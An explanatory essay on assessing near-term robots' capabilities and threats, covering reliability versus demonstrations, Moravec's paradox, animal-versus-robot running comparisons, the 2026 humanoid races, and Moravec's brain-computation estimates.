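# How experts assess the capability and threat of near-term robots

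## What an assessment of robots has to establish

Experts who assess robots judge what the machines can do in the physical world, how soon they will be able to do more, and how much harm they could cause. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered object that senses itself or its surroundings and produces physical effects on the world. This covers factory arms, drones, self-driving cars, legged machines, humanoids (robots that mimic a person's shape and movements) and the instruments that surgeons steer from a console. "Near-term" means roughly the next ten years, to about 2036.

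On 26 August 2026 the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. It then crashed into a padded barrier, as did several of its rivals. Staff sprayed the machines on the ground with fire extinguishers and carried nearly all the runners off on stretchers, according to the Associated Press in *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

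The race settled one thing: a robot can cover 100 metres of flat track faster than any person has. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had commented on a record run the day before, which also ended in a fall. The more difficult matters, he told CNA, in *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*, are whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working. Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at Oregon State University whom the Associated Press quoted, wants to see humanoids work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories. These are different demands, and a robot can meet one of them while failing the rest. An assessor therefore has to keep five questions apart:

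1. Can the robot do the task once?
2. Can it do the task reliably?
3. Can it do the task in new places and with new objects?
4. Can companies make it and run it in large numbers?
5. Could someone, or something, use it to do harm?

In a demonstration, a developer shows a robot doing a task at least once, usually in conditions the developer has chosen. In Beijing, those conditions included a predictable track with a mat at the end. The phone maker Honor also lengthened the legs of its sprinter, Lightning, by 10 centimetres before the Games (The Indian Express, 2026). Such preparation is not improper, but a demonstration shows only that the task is possible. A robot that succeeds once could have a success rate of 95% or 20%.

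Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help, and small failure rates matter more in long jobs. If a robot completes each step of a job 99 times in 100, and one failed step ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job only about 37 times in 100. Becoming reliable after a first success can take a long time. The roboticist Benjie Holson, in an interview with Béchard, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, pointed out that the self-driving car company Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 and that he could not buy a ride until 2024. Those fifteen years are longer than the near term, though one company's history is weak evidence for a general rule.

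Roboticists use "transfer" to mean success with objects, places or tasks that a robot was not trained on. A robot can do paid work without much transfer. In May 2026 a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute, at about 40 seconds a box (Galbot said that newer installations run twice as fast). Galbot had to train the robot on each new item the warehouse stocked. Holson expects the same problem with the best laboratory results. He told Béchard that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He thinks each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

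Using robots in large numbers raises questions of price, battery life and repair. Stanford University puts average selling prices for humanoids as high as $200,000 in 2024, and lists short battery life, wasted energy and safety among the obstacles to keeping one at home. The Beijing Games brought together 2,056 robots, but they came from 666 teams, about three robots per team, with staff standing by. Deployment is a harder test because it means regular use outside the laboratory, where failures have consequences for someone.

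An assessment has to judge the threat from a robot separately from its ability to do useful work. A robot that isn't ready for a factory can still be dangerous, and skill at household tasks doesn't make a robot a serious weapon. A warehouse needs a machine that works nearly every time, whereas an attacker who sends twenty cheap drones may need only one to arrive. Stanford University's list of military robot types includes quadcopters that destroy themselves on their targets and ground vehicles with guns or grenade launchers, none of which need the dexterity to fold a shirt or open a jar.

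### The basic terms

An actuator is the part of a robot that produces movement, such as an electric motor in its knee. Muscles do the same job in animals. Assessors try to distinguish between two kinds of activity that use actuators. Locomotion is moving the body from place to place, as the Beijing sprinters did. Manipulation is grasping, moving and changing objects, such as picking up a can of Coke.

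Manipulation is usually harder to program than locomotion because the robot has to predict how objects will react to what it does. When a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado of the robotics company Bracket Bot told Understanding AI. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told the same newsletter that manipulation is the unsolved problem behind more than 90% of the value in robotics. That number is a figure of speech from someone in the business rather than a measurement, but most physical work does consist of handling things.

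An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts without a person controlling its movements. This does not require much intelligence, and even a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the furniture is autonomous. Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, as a surgeon does with a surgical robot. The two can look identical to an audience. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. According to Understanding AI, it was pretty clear that people were operating them remotely, because the hardware was good enough for bartending and the software was not. A teleoperated display shows what a robot's motors and hands can do, but only an autonomous one also shows how well the robot can control them itself. The distinction may matter less when assessing potential harm, since a teleoperated robot can be enough for an attacker.

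A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robot tasks. Its training data is made up of episodes, each a full record of what a robot observed and did during one task and how the task came out. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, adapted its model to turn a sock inside out. Its researchers teleoperated the robot, controlling its movements themselves, until they had 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. They then trained the model further on those examples, and the robot learned to do the task autonomously. A video of a person controlling a robot may therefore show either faked autonomy or the collection of training data.

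### Moravec's paradox

A robot that can sprint or turn a backflip may still be unable to clear a table, though people who watch it tend to assume that it could. The best-known explanation of this mistake comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers proved theorems, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The pure reasoning programs performed at about the level of first-year university students, but even the best programs that ran the arms needed hours to find and lift a few blocks on a table, and they often failed.

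His other example is chess. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would have been complex and unreliable with the robotics of 1991. Moravec's paradox is the general observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

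Moravec used evolution to explain why computers beat people at arithmetic but lag far behind them at perceiving and moving. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, though they failed to notice because until recently they had no competition. By comparing the circuits of the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, he roughly estimated that matching one retina takes a billion computations a second, and matching a whole brain takes ten trillion. He judged the average computer of the day to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. Extrapolating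 from a retina to a whole brain is a large step, so his ranking of these three kinds of task is more reliable than his figures of a million.

A skill's evolutionary age only partly explains how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that basic communication is also very old, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people do. He adds the condition that getting better at the skill must have greatly improved survival and reproduction. The result surprises people, he says, because they judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers outdo ordinary ones. Strong selection has made nearly everyone good at seeing and grasping, so the differences between people are small and these skills look easy, whereas chess ability varies enormously and chess looks hard.

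Another mistake is to infer a robot's general competence from a single performance. A person who can run 100 metres in ten seconds can also stop, walk round a chair and open a door, but the same run by a robot is hardly any evidence that it can do these things. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, said that one such performance "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human", as Scientific American recalled in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. A human shape probably makes this mistake more likely. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are poor judges of what is impressive in robotics.

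The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, on AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested it. A test would need to compare how difficult a fair sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers instead remember the interesting cases and forget the thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those tasks out makes it look as though whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. He also worries that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem that would stay hard until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012, using ideas that mostly existed before Moravec published.

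The objection succeeds against the paradox as a forecasting rule. The Beijing race is also evidence against such a rule. Running is an ancient skill that evolution has selected for heavily, yet a robot has now outpaced every human at one narrow version of it, while robots still struggle with soft drink cans. An assessor can still use a more modest conclusion, that a task being easy for people is no reason to expect robots to be able to do it next. This holds whether the tasks people find easy tend to be hard for robots, as Moravec claims, or human difficulty has no particular relation to robot difficulty, as Narayanan claims.

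Moravec had watched one fashion after another in AI produce "simple showcase demonstrations" and then stall on real problems. Yet he expected a mass-produced universal robot in about a decade, with a first generation between 2000 and 2010 that would, among other things, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In August 2026 the *People's Daily*, China's official newspaper, still placed housekeeping and caregiving robots in "the pilot and validation phase", as CNA reported.

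### Who makes the assessments

Roboticists can best judge whether a robot can do a task once and how often it succeeds, because they see the attempts left out of videos. Some also set tests for the whole field, such as the 15 manipulation tasks Holson published in September 2025, which include opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Many roboticists work for companies that sell robots or robot software, which is a reason to give their cautious remarks extra weight.

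Biomechanics researchers study how bodies produce movement. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) compare animals with machines in the five subsystems that running requires: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. They judge the resulting running performance by agility, range and robustness. The comparison is relevant to a robot's reliability and to how it will cope with unfamiliar ground, but it covers only locomotion and leaves out manufacturing cost.

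Forecasters try to predict when robots will be reliable, transfer their skills to new settings and be used on a large scale. The research organisation Epoch AI grades how close a task is to practical use, based on a robot's success rate, speed relative to a human, cost, and ability to handle new environments and objects. It selects tasks partly by whether enough demonstrations or deployments exist to judge them. This is sensible, but the grades will tend to leave out work done in secret.

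Security analysts start with the harm robots could do. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines the risk to national security if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) came to control mobile and dexterous robots. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about a robot insurgency, in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. Studies of this kind mostly assume the capability and examine its consequences. They have to rely on other research to judge whether robot hands will be good enough by a given year.

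AI risk researchers ask whether an AI system that operates robots itself could cause harm. The Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic tests whether general-purpose chat models with no robotics training can control four-legged and humanoid robots. Its tests mainly measure whether a model can do a task at all and how reliably, so any conclusion about harm is a further inference.

Some of the disagreement among experts starts when a finding passes from one of these groups to another without its conditions. A roboticist who says that a humanoid can open doors may mean that it opened one type of door, in one room, on half of its attempts. A security analyst who uses the same words in a scenario needs a robot that can get through the doors of a building it has never entered, without a human operator.

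## Comparing a robot's body with an animal's

Animals are the obvious standard for legged robots, since both have to support and move a body with limbs. An assessor can compare a whole robot with a whole animal, for instance by racing a robot dog against a real one. The result is direct evidence of what the robot can do, but it doesn't show why one was faster, and it holds only for that robot, that dog and that track. An assessor can also compare parts, such as a motor with a muscle or a battery with body fat. These comparisons show engineers where a machine is weak, and they apply to many robots at once. But they can mislead, because a robot made of excellent parts may still run badly.

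In their 2024 review, Burden and colleagues compared robots and animals both as wholes and part by part, but they put numbers mainly on the parts. Two of them, Thomas Libby and Maxwell Donelan, had started in 2014 with a larger plan for a "datasheet" that would score runners of every size, from ants to elephants, on every known measure. *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden's essay on how the review came about, gives a scientific and a sociological reason for dropping that plan. The scientific reason is that existing measures of qualities such as agility fail to capture what seems intuitively clear. The group considered deriving all the measures from a runner's "reachable set", roughly every combination of position, speed and posture it could get into, given its design, its controls and the ground, but nobody has a practical way to compute that set. The sociological reason is that they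 did not want to "dunk on our colleagues" or argue endlessly about why someone's robot had scored badly.

Because of this tact, the review's main judgement, that animals run better than robots, rests on examples and a coarse chart, so it is hard to say exactly which result would overturn it.

In 2024 Burden and colleagues found animals ahead of robots in range, agility and robustness. Range is the distance a runner covers on its own. Agility includes speed, jumping and turning. Robustness means keeping up range and agility when the body or the ground changes. The longest walk by a robot on one battery charge was 65 kilometres. The robot, called Ranger, walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. Exceptional human athletes run hundreds of kilometres over several days. The fastest robots were approaching the speed of similar-sized animals on regular ground, but animals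 were still faster at every size, and their lead grew on loose or uneven ground. Robots also slow down sharply under a heavy load or with a damaged leg, whereas a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many insects and lizards shed a limb to distract a predator and keep going.

### The five subsystems

To find the cause, the group divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. They excluded anything that no self-contained runner uses, such as spider silk or nuclear reactors. Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*, gives the figures, the most important of which are these:

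| Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Useful energy stored (kWh per kg) | Fat: 6.7 | Petrol: 2.7; battery: 0.2 |
| Power delivered (kW per kg) | Metabolism: 1.2 | Petrol engine: 0.2; battery: 10.9 |
| Frame stiffness relative to density (MPa·m³/kg) | Bone and insect cuticle: under 10 | Metals: under 30; carbon fibre: 71 |
| Frame strength relative to density (kPa·m³/kg) | Bone and insect cuticle: under 90 | Metals: under 200; carbon fibre: 516 |
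| Peak torque, or turning force (N·m per kg) | Muscle: 6 to 133 | Electric motor: 14 to 164 |
| Actuator power (W per kg) | Muscle: 50 to 350 | Electric motor: 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Smallest detectable strain (stretch as a share of length) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Animals have their clearest advantage in the power subsystem. Cells convert fat into usable energy at about 70% efficiency, against 25% for a small petrol engine, and fat tissue is nearly all fuel. The review puts fat 50 times ahead of batteries, while the supplement's own figures give about 33 times. But a petrol pump delivers the equivalent of a person's daily energy intake in a fraction of a second, and Burden concedes that the animal's advantage disappears if there are petrol stations or electrical outlets along the way.

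Carbon fibre makes a stiffer and stronger frame than bone for the same weight. Stiffness and strength don't account for bone's internal structure, which resists the spread of cracks. Tendons store and return more energy per kilogram than carbon fibre, though rubber and Kevlar store even more.

Electric motors outperform muscle in power. They can match its torque if engineers add gears or screws, plus a spring so that the joint still gives way when the foot hits the ground. At insect size, muscle has the advantage because small electric motors lose much of their power and torque. Robots of that size often use piezoelectric actuators, crystals that bend under voltage, which roughly match muscle in power but produce less torque.

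The best light sensors and the best eyes can both respond to a single photon, and a human eye has about 100 million receptors, as many as a high-end phone camera has pixels. Robots have far fewer sensors for touch and body position than people do. A robot usually has about one angle sensor per joint, fewer than a hundred in all, whereas Burden and colleagues say a person has roughly 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors. Their supplement lists a tenth as many, 20,000 and 5,000, but even those figures far exceed the robot's. An animal with so many sensors can lose some and keep running, and it can feel the ground with its whole body.

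Robots also have the advantage in some aspects of control and animals in others. Network cables carry signals with at least 1,000 times less delay than nerves, but brains have far more neurons than the chips built to imitate them. Nobody knows how many neurons an animal needs to run.

### Why good parts make poor runners

Differences between individual parts don't explain why robots run worse than animals. Fat and dense touch sensing favour animals, but most of the other comparisons are level or favour machines. Burden and colleagues conclude that animals are better integrated, meaning that their parts work better together. To support this, they imagine a cyborg with the best available parts: fat for fuel, a carbon-fibre frame, muscles, sensors all over the body, fast cables and an enormous brain. They doubt that roboticists could make it run like an animal. They suspect that even a simulated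 runner with an unbreakable frame, ideal motors and perfect information about itself would be less agile and robust than real animals.

The argument depends heavily on that last step, which is a suspicion. The review reports no such simulation. The rest of the argument is by elimination. If the parts are good and the whole is poor, the fault must lie in the combination. That reasoning depends on how complete the list of parts is and how well the parts are measured. Burden partly concedes this when he writes that the results could mean that roboticists measure the wrong things about parts, since the scores evidently fail to predict how well the whole robot runs. He allows two exceptions to the conclusion. A cyborg that had to run as far as possible without refuelling would benefit enormously from fat. Sensors throughout the body could also help a lot on rough ground, but he concludes from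 the simulated cyborg that roboticists would not know how to use the extra information.

The review lists four obstacles to better integration: engineers lack measures of running performance to aim for, improving one part can make another worse, parts can behave together in ways nobody could predict from each part alone, and there are too many possible combinations to try them all. Kaushik Jayaram, a co-author, gives an example of the second obstacle in CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why*: a designer who optimises for forward speed may lose turning ability. HAMR-Jr, a robot he helped design that fits on a penny, moves quickly forwards and backwards but less well sideways or over bumps, while a cockroach can cross gravel easily and run up a wall.

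### Adjusting for size

Jayaram also says that HAMR-Jr sprints at speeds equivalent to a cheetah's. The robot is the size of a coin, so this can only be true relative to its size. Comparing runners of different sizes requires measures that account for size, and three are very common.

The cost of transport is the energy needed to move one unit of weight over one unit of distance:

C = P / (m g v)

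Here P is the power the runner uses in watts, m its mass in kilograms, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and v its speed in metres per second. The units cancel, so the same scale works for a mouse and a lorry, and lower is better. Ranger weighed 9.9 kilograms, of which an estimated 2.3 were battery. Nautilus' *Why Animals Run Faster than Robots* (2024) reports that it covered 65 kilometres in 30 hours and 49 minutes, an average of 0.59 m/s. If its battery held 0.19 kWh per kilogram, the average for four more recent robots in the supplement, and was empty at the end, Ranger used about 14 watts. That gives a cost of transport of 14 / (9.9 × 9.81 × 0.59), or roughly 0.25. Burden and colleagues put Ranger's cost of transport at half that of a walking person. Ranger was extremely efficient but also slow, fragile and confined to a track, which is a good reason not to rank robots on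 this measure alone.

Rearranging the formula gives a robot's range. If a share f of its mass is battery, and each kilogram of battery holds e joules of useful energy, then the distance on one charge is:

R = f e / (g C)

The four robots in the supplement, all four-legged, carried about 9% of their mass as battery. If each kilogram of battery stores 684,000 joules (0.19 kWh), their range in kilometres would be 6.3 divided by their cost of transport. A robot with the same share of battery would need a cost of transport below 0.3 to finish a half-marathon on one charge.

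The Froude number compares speeds between runners with different leg lengths:

Fr = v² / (g l)

The Froude number is v²/(gl), where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is leg length. It comes from the mechanics of walking, in which the body swings over a straight leg along an arc of radius l. To stay on that arc, the body needs a downward acceleration of v²/l, and gravity can supply no more than g. At a Froude number above 1, the body would leave the ground, so the robot or animal can't walk this way and has to run. In 1983 the zoologists R. McNeill Alexander and A. S. Jayes proposed that four-legged mammals of different sizes move in similar ways at equal Froude numbers. Roboticists have taken up the idea, and *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (2026) cites it. At a fixed Froude number, speed grows with the square root of leg length, so a racing robot with one-metre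 legs would be about 5% faster than one with 90-centimetre legs.

### What goes on the scales

Power density is an actuator's mechanical power divided by its mass. The result depends heavily on what the assessor includes in the mass.

Burden and colleagues say that the best electric motors produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle. They base this on a range of 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram for typical motors that drive a joint directly. Muscle figures range from 50 for a cockroach's hind leg to 350 for a quail's flight muscle, with 117 for the human muscles that straighten the knee. But a bare motor spins much too fast for a knee and turns it too weakly, so most strong robot joints also contain gears or a screw, and often a spring. Burden and colleagues list one such joint, from the University of Texas, at 94 watts per kilogram when its transmission is included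 in the weight, which is less than the figure for the human knee muscles.

That example is unflattering, since two other complete joints on the list do better, at 329 and 426. The figures also cover different time periods. Many of the motor figures are maxima, which a motor may hold only until it gets hot, whereas the muscle figures are averages over whole cycles of movement, including the time when the muscle isn't shortening and so produces no power. Actuators can also deliver much less power once installed. The piezoelectric actuators of HAMR, HAMR-Jr's predecessor, delivered over 300 watts per kilogram at their natural frequency on their own, but 38 when they had to move the robot's legs.

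Including the weight of the energy supply can change the ranking again, because a robot's joint that outperforms muscle in a sprint can fall behind it on a long journey. The joint that delivers 329 watts per kilogram is a motorised ankle from MIT, which weighs 1.06 kilograms without its supporting structure and produces 350 watts. A battery of about 30 grams could deliver that power for a moment. Running the ankle at full power for an hour would take about 1.8 kilograms of battery, even with no losses, and the combined power density would fall to 120 watts per kilogram. For two hours, it would fall to 74. Enough fat for two hours would add only about a tenth to the weight of a human muscle, which would still deliver around 105 watts per kilogram if it could keep going, but the human figure comes from tests lasting five to ten minutes.

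An assessor who reads that robot actuators are stronger than muscle should ask what the comparison included. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) reports that actuators in a set of robots had, on average, 340% higher power density than their biological counterparts. Its table also gives each actuator's or muscle's share of body weight, which is useful because an animal can make up for weaker muscle by having more of it.

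### A robot against the mammal trend

In 2017 Myriam Hirt and colleagues published a law that relates the top speed of running animals to their mass. It allows a comparison of whole machines with whole animals without choosing a particular animal:

v = 25.5 m^0.26 (1 − e^(−22 m^−0.6))

Mass is in kilograms and speed in kilometres per hour. The first part makes speed rise with mass. The part in brackets lowers it for heavy animals, because they take longer to accelerate and their muscles run out of quickly available energy before they reach the speed set by the first part. The law gives 2.6 m/s for a 20-gram mouse, 16.6 m/s for a 36-kilogram mammal and 8.6 m/s for a four-tonne elephant.

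The middle figure matters because a four-legged robot called BlackPanther2, or BP2, weighs 36 kilograms. For a mammal of that mass, the first part of the formula is 25.5 × 2.54 = 64.7 and the bracket is 0.923, which gives a speed of 59.7 km/h, or 16.6 m/s. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) prints the law without units, but kilometres per hour is the only plausible reading, because if the result were in metres per second, the mammal would run at 215 km/h.

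They report that BP2 reached 10.74 m/s outdoors and ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report 11.65 m/s outdoors and 100 metres in 11.67 seconds for a BP2 weighing 36.5 kilograms. Both papers also report 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, where the robot wore safety tethers that the researchers say did not hold it up or pull it along. In the table below, the speeds are the highest reported outdoors, and the sprinter is an elite athlete with an assumed mass of 70 kilograms. WildCat and Hound are older four-legged robots.

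| Runner | Mass (kg) | Top speed (m/s) | Speed from the mammal law (m/s) | Share of the mammal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hound | 45 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 35% |
| WildCat | 154 | 8.8 | 17.3 | 51% |
| BP2, pendulum paper | 36 | 10.74 | 16.6 | 65% |
| BP2, actuator paper | 36.5 | 11.65 | 16.6 | 70% |
| Human sprinter | 70 | 12 | 17.5 | 68% |

The last row is probably the most useful for interpreting robot records. Even elite human sprinters are slow for mammals of their size, so a robot that beats them has passed a fairly low standard. The law is a trend through the data, so some species run much faster than it predicts.

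Other measures give a different order. Tao and colleagues give BP2 a Froude number of 21.4, which matches a leg length of 0.55 metres, the robot's full standing height. (Adding up the leg segments in their model gives 0.50 metres and a Froude number of 23.5.) A sprinter with one-metre legs who runs at 12 m/s has a Froude number of about 15. The sprinter is faster than BP2 in metres per second, about level with it relative to mass, and well behind it relative to leg length. An assessor who wants to know whether a robot could catch a person needs the speed in metres per second, while the other two measures are more useful to an engineer judging the design of a small robot.

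The figures come from people with an interest in the result. Five of the pendulum paper's eleven authors list MirrorMe, a Chinese robotics company, among their affiliations, yet the paper declares no competing interests. Two of the actuator paper's six authors work at MirrorMe. The teams measured speed themselves with satellite positioning, and the pendulum team also used an external tracking system. These methods are reasonable, but neither paper mentions an independent timekeeper. BP2's time of 12.2 seconds would have earned Level III among men and Level I among women under China's standards for athletes. Tao and colleagues are too generous in saying that it meets Level II, which their own table puts at 11.74 seconds for men.

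With those reservations, BP2 is the best evidence so far for what Burden's group said about integration. Its hind-leg motors peaked at 1,620 and 1,765 watts, and Hound's at about 1,706 watts. BP2 ran 65% faster than Hound's best reported speed in any setting, 6.5 m/s, though it was also a fifth lighter. Tao and colleagues attribute much of this to the way the legs interact. Designers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible, but BP2's are relatively heavy and pass energy to one another through the trunk. In their model of a 10 m/s run, reversing the direction of a thigh takes about 250 newton-metres, 2.5 times what the motor can produce, and the movement of the rest of the body supplies much of the difference.

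The actuator paper reports a further gain from changing how the controller learned. Such controllers learn in simulation, and if the simulated motors are too strong, the controller learns movements that the real motors cannot make. Tao and colleagues modelled how the torque of a real motor falls at high speed, and stopped commanding the simulated robot to run at speeds far from its current one. In simulation, these changes raised its top speed from 9.4 to 12.4 m/s with the same body.

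A third measure in the pendulum paper resembles the inverse of cost of transport. It divides a robot's weight times its speed by its "maximum motor power envelope". BP2 scores 1.475, while most four-legged robots score between 0.6 and 0.8. The published figures reproduce BP2's score only if the power is that of a single motor (120 newton-metres times 21.4 radians per second), although every joint has its own motor. The score is acceptable for ranking robots with similar layouts, but it does not measure efficiency and cannot be compared with an animal's efficiency.

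### The races of 2025 and 2026

Burden and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that they expected robots to outrun animals someday. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, the fastest humanoid ran 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. In 2026 humanoids ran it in 9.39, 8.86 and finally 8.64 seconds, the last at an average of 11.6 m/s. The best time fell by 60% in a year, even though humanoids have to balance on two legs. In April 2026 a humanoid also beat the human half-marathon record, finishing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds at an average of 7.0 m/s.

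These times also affect the pendulum paper's claim that BP2 was the first legged robot to pass 10 m/s. A humanoid that covers 100 metres in 9.39 seconds averages 10.65 m/s from a standing start, so its top speed must be higher. Tao and colleagues don't date their record run, so BP2 may still have been first, but it is not the only legged robot to have passed 10 m/s. Over 100 metres it is well behind the humanoids, averaging 8.2 m/s in its 12.2-second run and 8.6 m/s in the faster one. The actuator paper claims only a record for four-legged robots, which the humanoids' times don't affect.

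The animals and machines covered the same distance on flat ground, but several other conditions differed, which limits what we can conclude from the races about how the two compare.

Leg length is the simplest feature to compare. Honor could add 10 centimetres to its sprinting robot's legs before the Games, which no human athlete can do. The robot's speed is real, but part of the improvement may have come from making the machine larger. If the team published the leg length, readers could use the Froude number to work out how much.

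Cooling matters far more in a long race than in a sprint. When BP2 ran above 10 m/s on the treadmill, its hottest joint warmed by about 1.8 °C per second, and after 86 seconds the motors had too little torque left to keep the robot balanced. At that rate, a run of 8.64 seconds would warm the hottest joint by about 16 °C. A 50:26 half-marathon lasts 3,026 seconds, so the robot must shed heat nearly as fast as it produces it. BP2's tests therefore cannot explain the half-marathon result, which required slower running, better cooling or both.

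Burden's group defines range as the distance covered autonomously and treats refuelling separately. If a team changes a robot's battery during a race, the finishing time is still a fair measure of speed over the course, but it is no longer evidence of range on one charge, so an assessor also needs the number of battery changes. Human runners take drinks during a race, but a drink does not replace most of their energy store. Raibo2, a four-legged Korean robot, has completed a full marathon on one charge.

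The robot sprinters in Beijing looked least like athletes when it came to stopping, terrain and repairs. Nearly all of them left on stretchers. A human sprinter slows down, turns round and can run the next heat. A proper comparison would include how many races each robot could run before needing repair.

### Which of the three qualities robots have overtaken

Robots have overtaken people in one component of agility, speed in a straight line on flat ground, but they are still slower than mammals in general. The record sprint averaged 11.6 m/s, while the law of Hirt and colleagues gives 17.5 m/s as the top speed of a typical 70-kilogram mammal. Burden's general statement that animals are faster at every size still holds for large dogs and antelopes, but not for humans. The race did not test other components of agility, such as turning, jumping and braking, though braking went badly. Tao and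 colleagues say that their analysis of BP2 likewise covers straight-line running and leaves out turns and sudden changes of direction.

Range is less clear. A humanoid is now faster than any person over 21 kilometres of road, which would have sounded unlikely in 2024. Over several hundred kilometres without outside help, people should still have the advantage. The supplement assumes that 18% of a person's mass is fat, and its four robots carried 9% of theirs as battery. Because fat stores much more energy per kilogram than a battery, the person has about 70 times as much useful energy for each kilogram of body. Not all of that fat is available for running, but to make up the rest, a robot would have to use extraordinarily little energy for its weight and the distance it covers. The shortage matters in open country but hardly at all in a city with electrical outlets.

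The races offer no evidence that robots have caught up with animals in robustness, and the falls in Beijing suggest they have not. The comparison is hard to make because nobody has agreed on how to measure robustness. Burden and colleagues called it "devilishly difficult to quantify" and gave only examples, so there is no animal figure to compare a robot's with. One simple test would be to run the same robot over gravel, then with a load, then with one joint disabled, and report each speed as a share of its speed on the track. A cockroach would do well on such a test, but the sprinting robots of 2026 have not been tested this way.

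## Comparing a robot's control with a nervous system

Control was the hardest of the five subsystems to compare. A large chip now holds about as many transistors as a human brain has neurons. A transistor clearly computes less than a neuron, but Burden knows of no rigorous attempt to measure how much less. His group therefore compared brains with chips built to imitate neurons, even though robots normally run on conventional processors.

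Assessors can get around this problem in three ways. They can estimate how many computer operations are equivalent to the work of a given amount of brain tissue, then check whether a robot carries enough computing power to match it. They can give an animal and a program the same task. Or they can have a person and a program control the same body, or a similar one, and see which performs better.

### From a retina to a whole brain

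The ten trillion computations a second that Moravec gave for a human brain in 1991 was one of several figures he proposed. The best-known version is ten times higher. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reached it in four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, so a full image takes a million detections.
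2. The retina processes about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

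The first three steps compare a piece of tissue with programs that do similar work. The fourth assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does, and the estimate depends heavily on this choice to scale by volume. By Moravec's counts, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give one trillion instructions a second instead of 100 trillion.

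In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain grew. In the 1970s he counted switching operations and got a trillion a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. He still expected an affordable computer of that power by roughly 2030, because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

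Moravec offered two checks on the result. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the estimate had been ten times higher. The second check compares memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the usual ratio in computers. This match depends on the one-byte figure, which is a guess.

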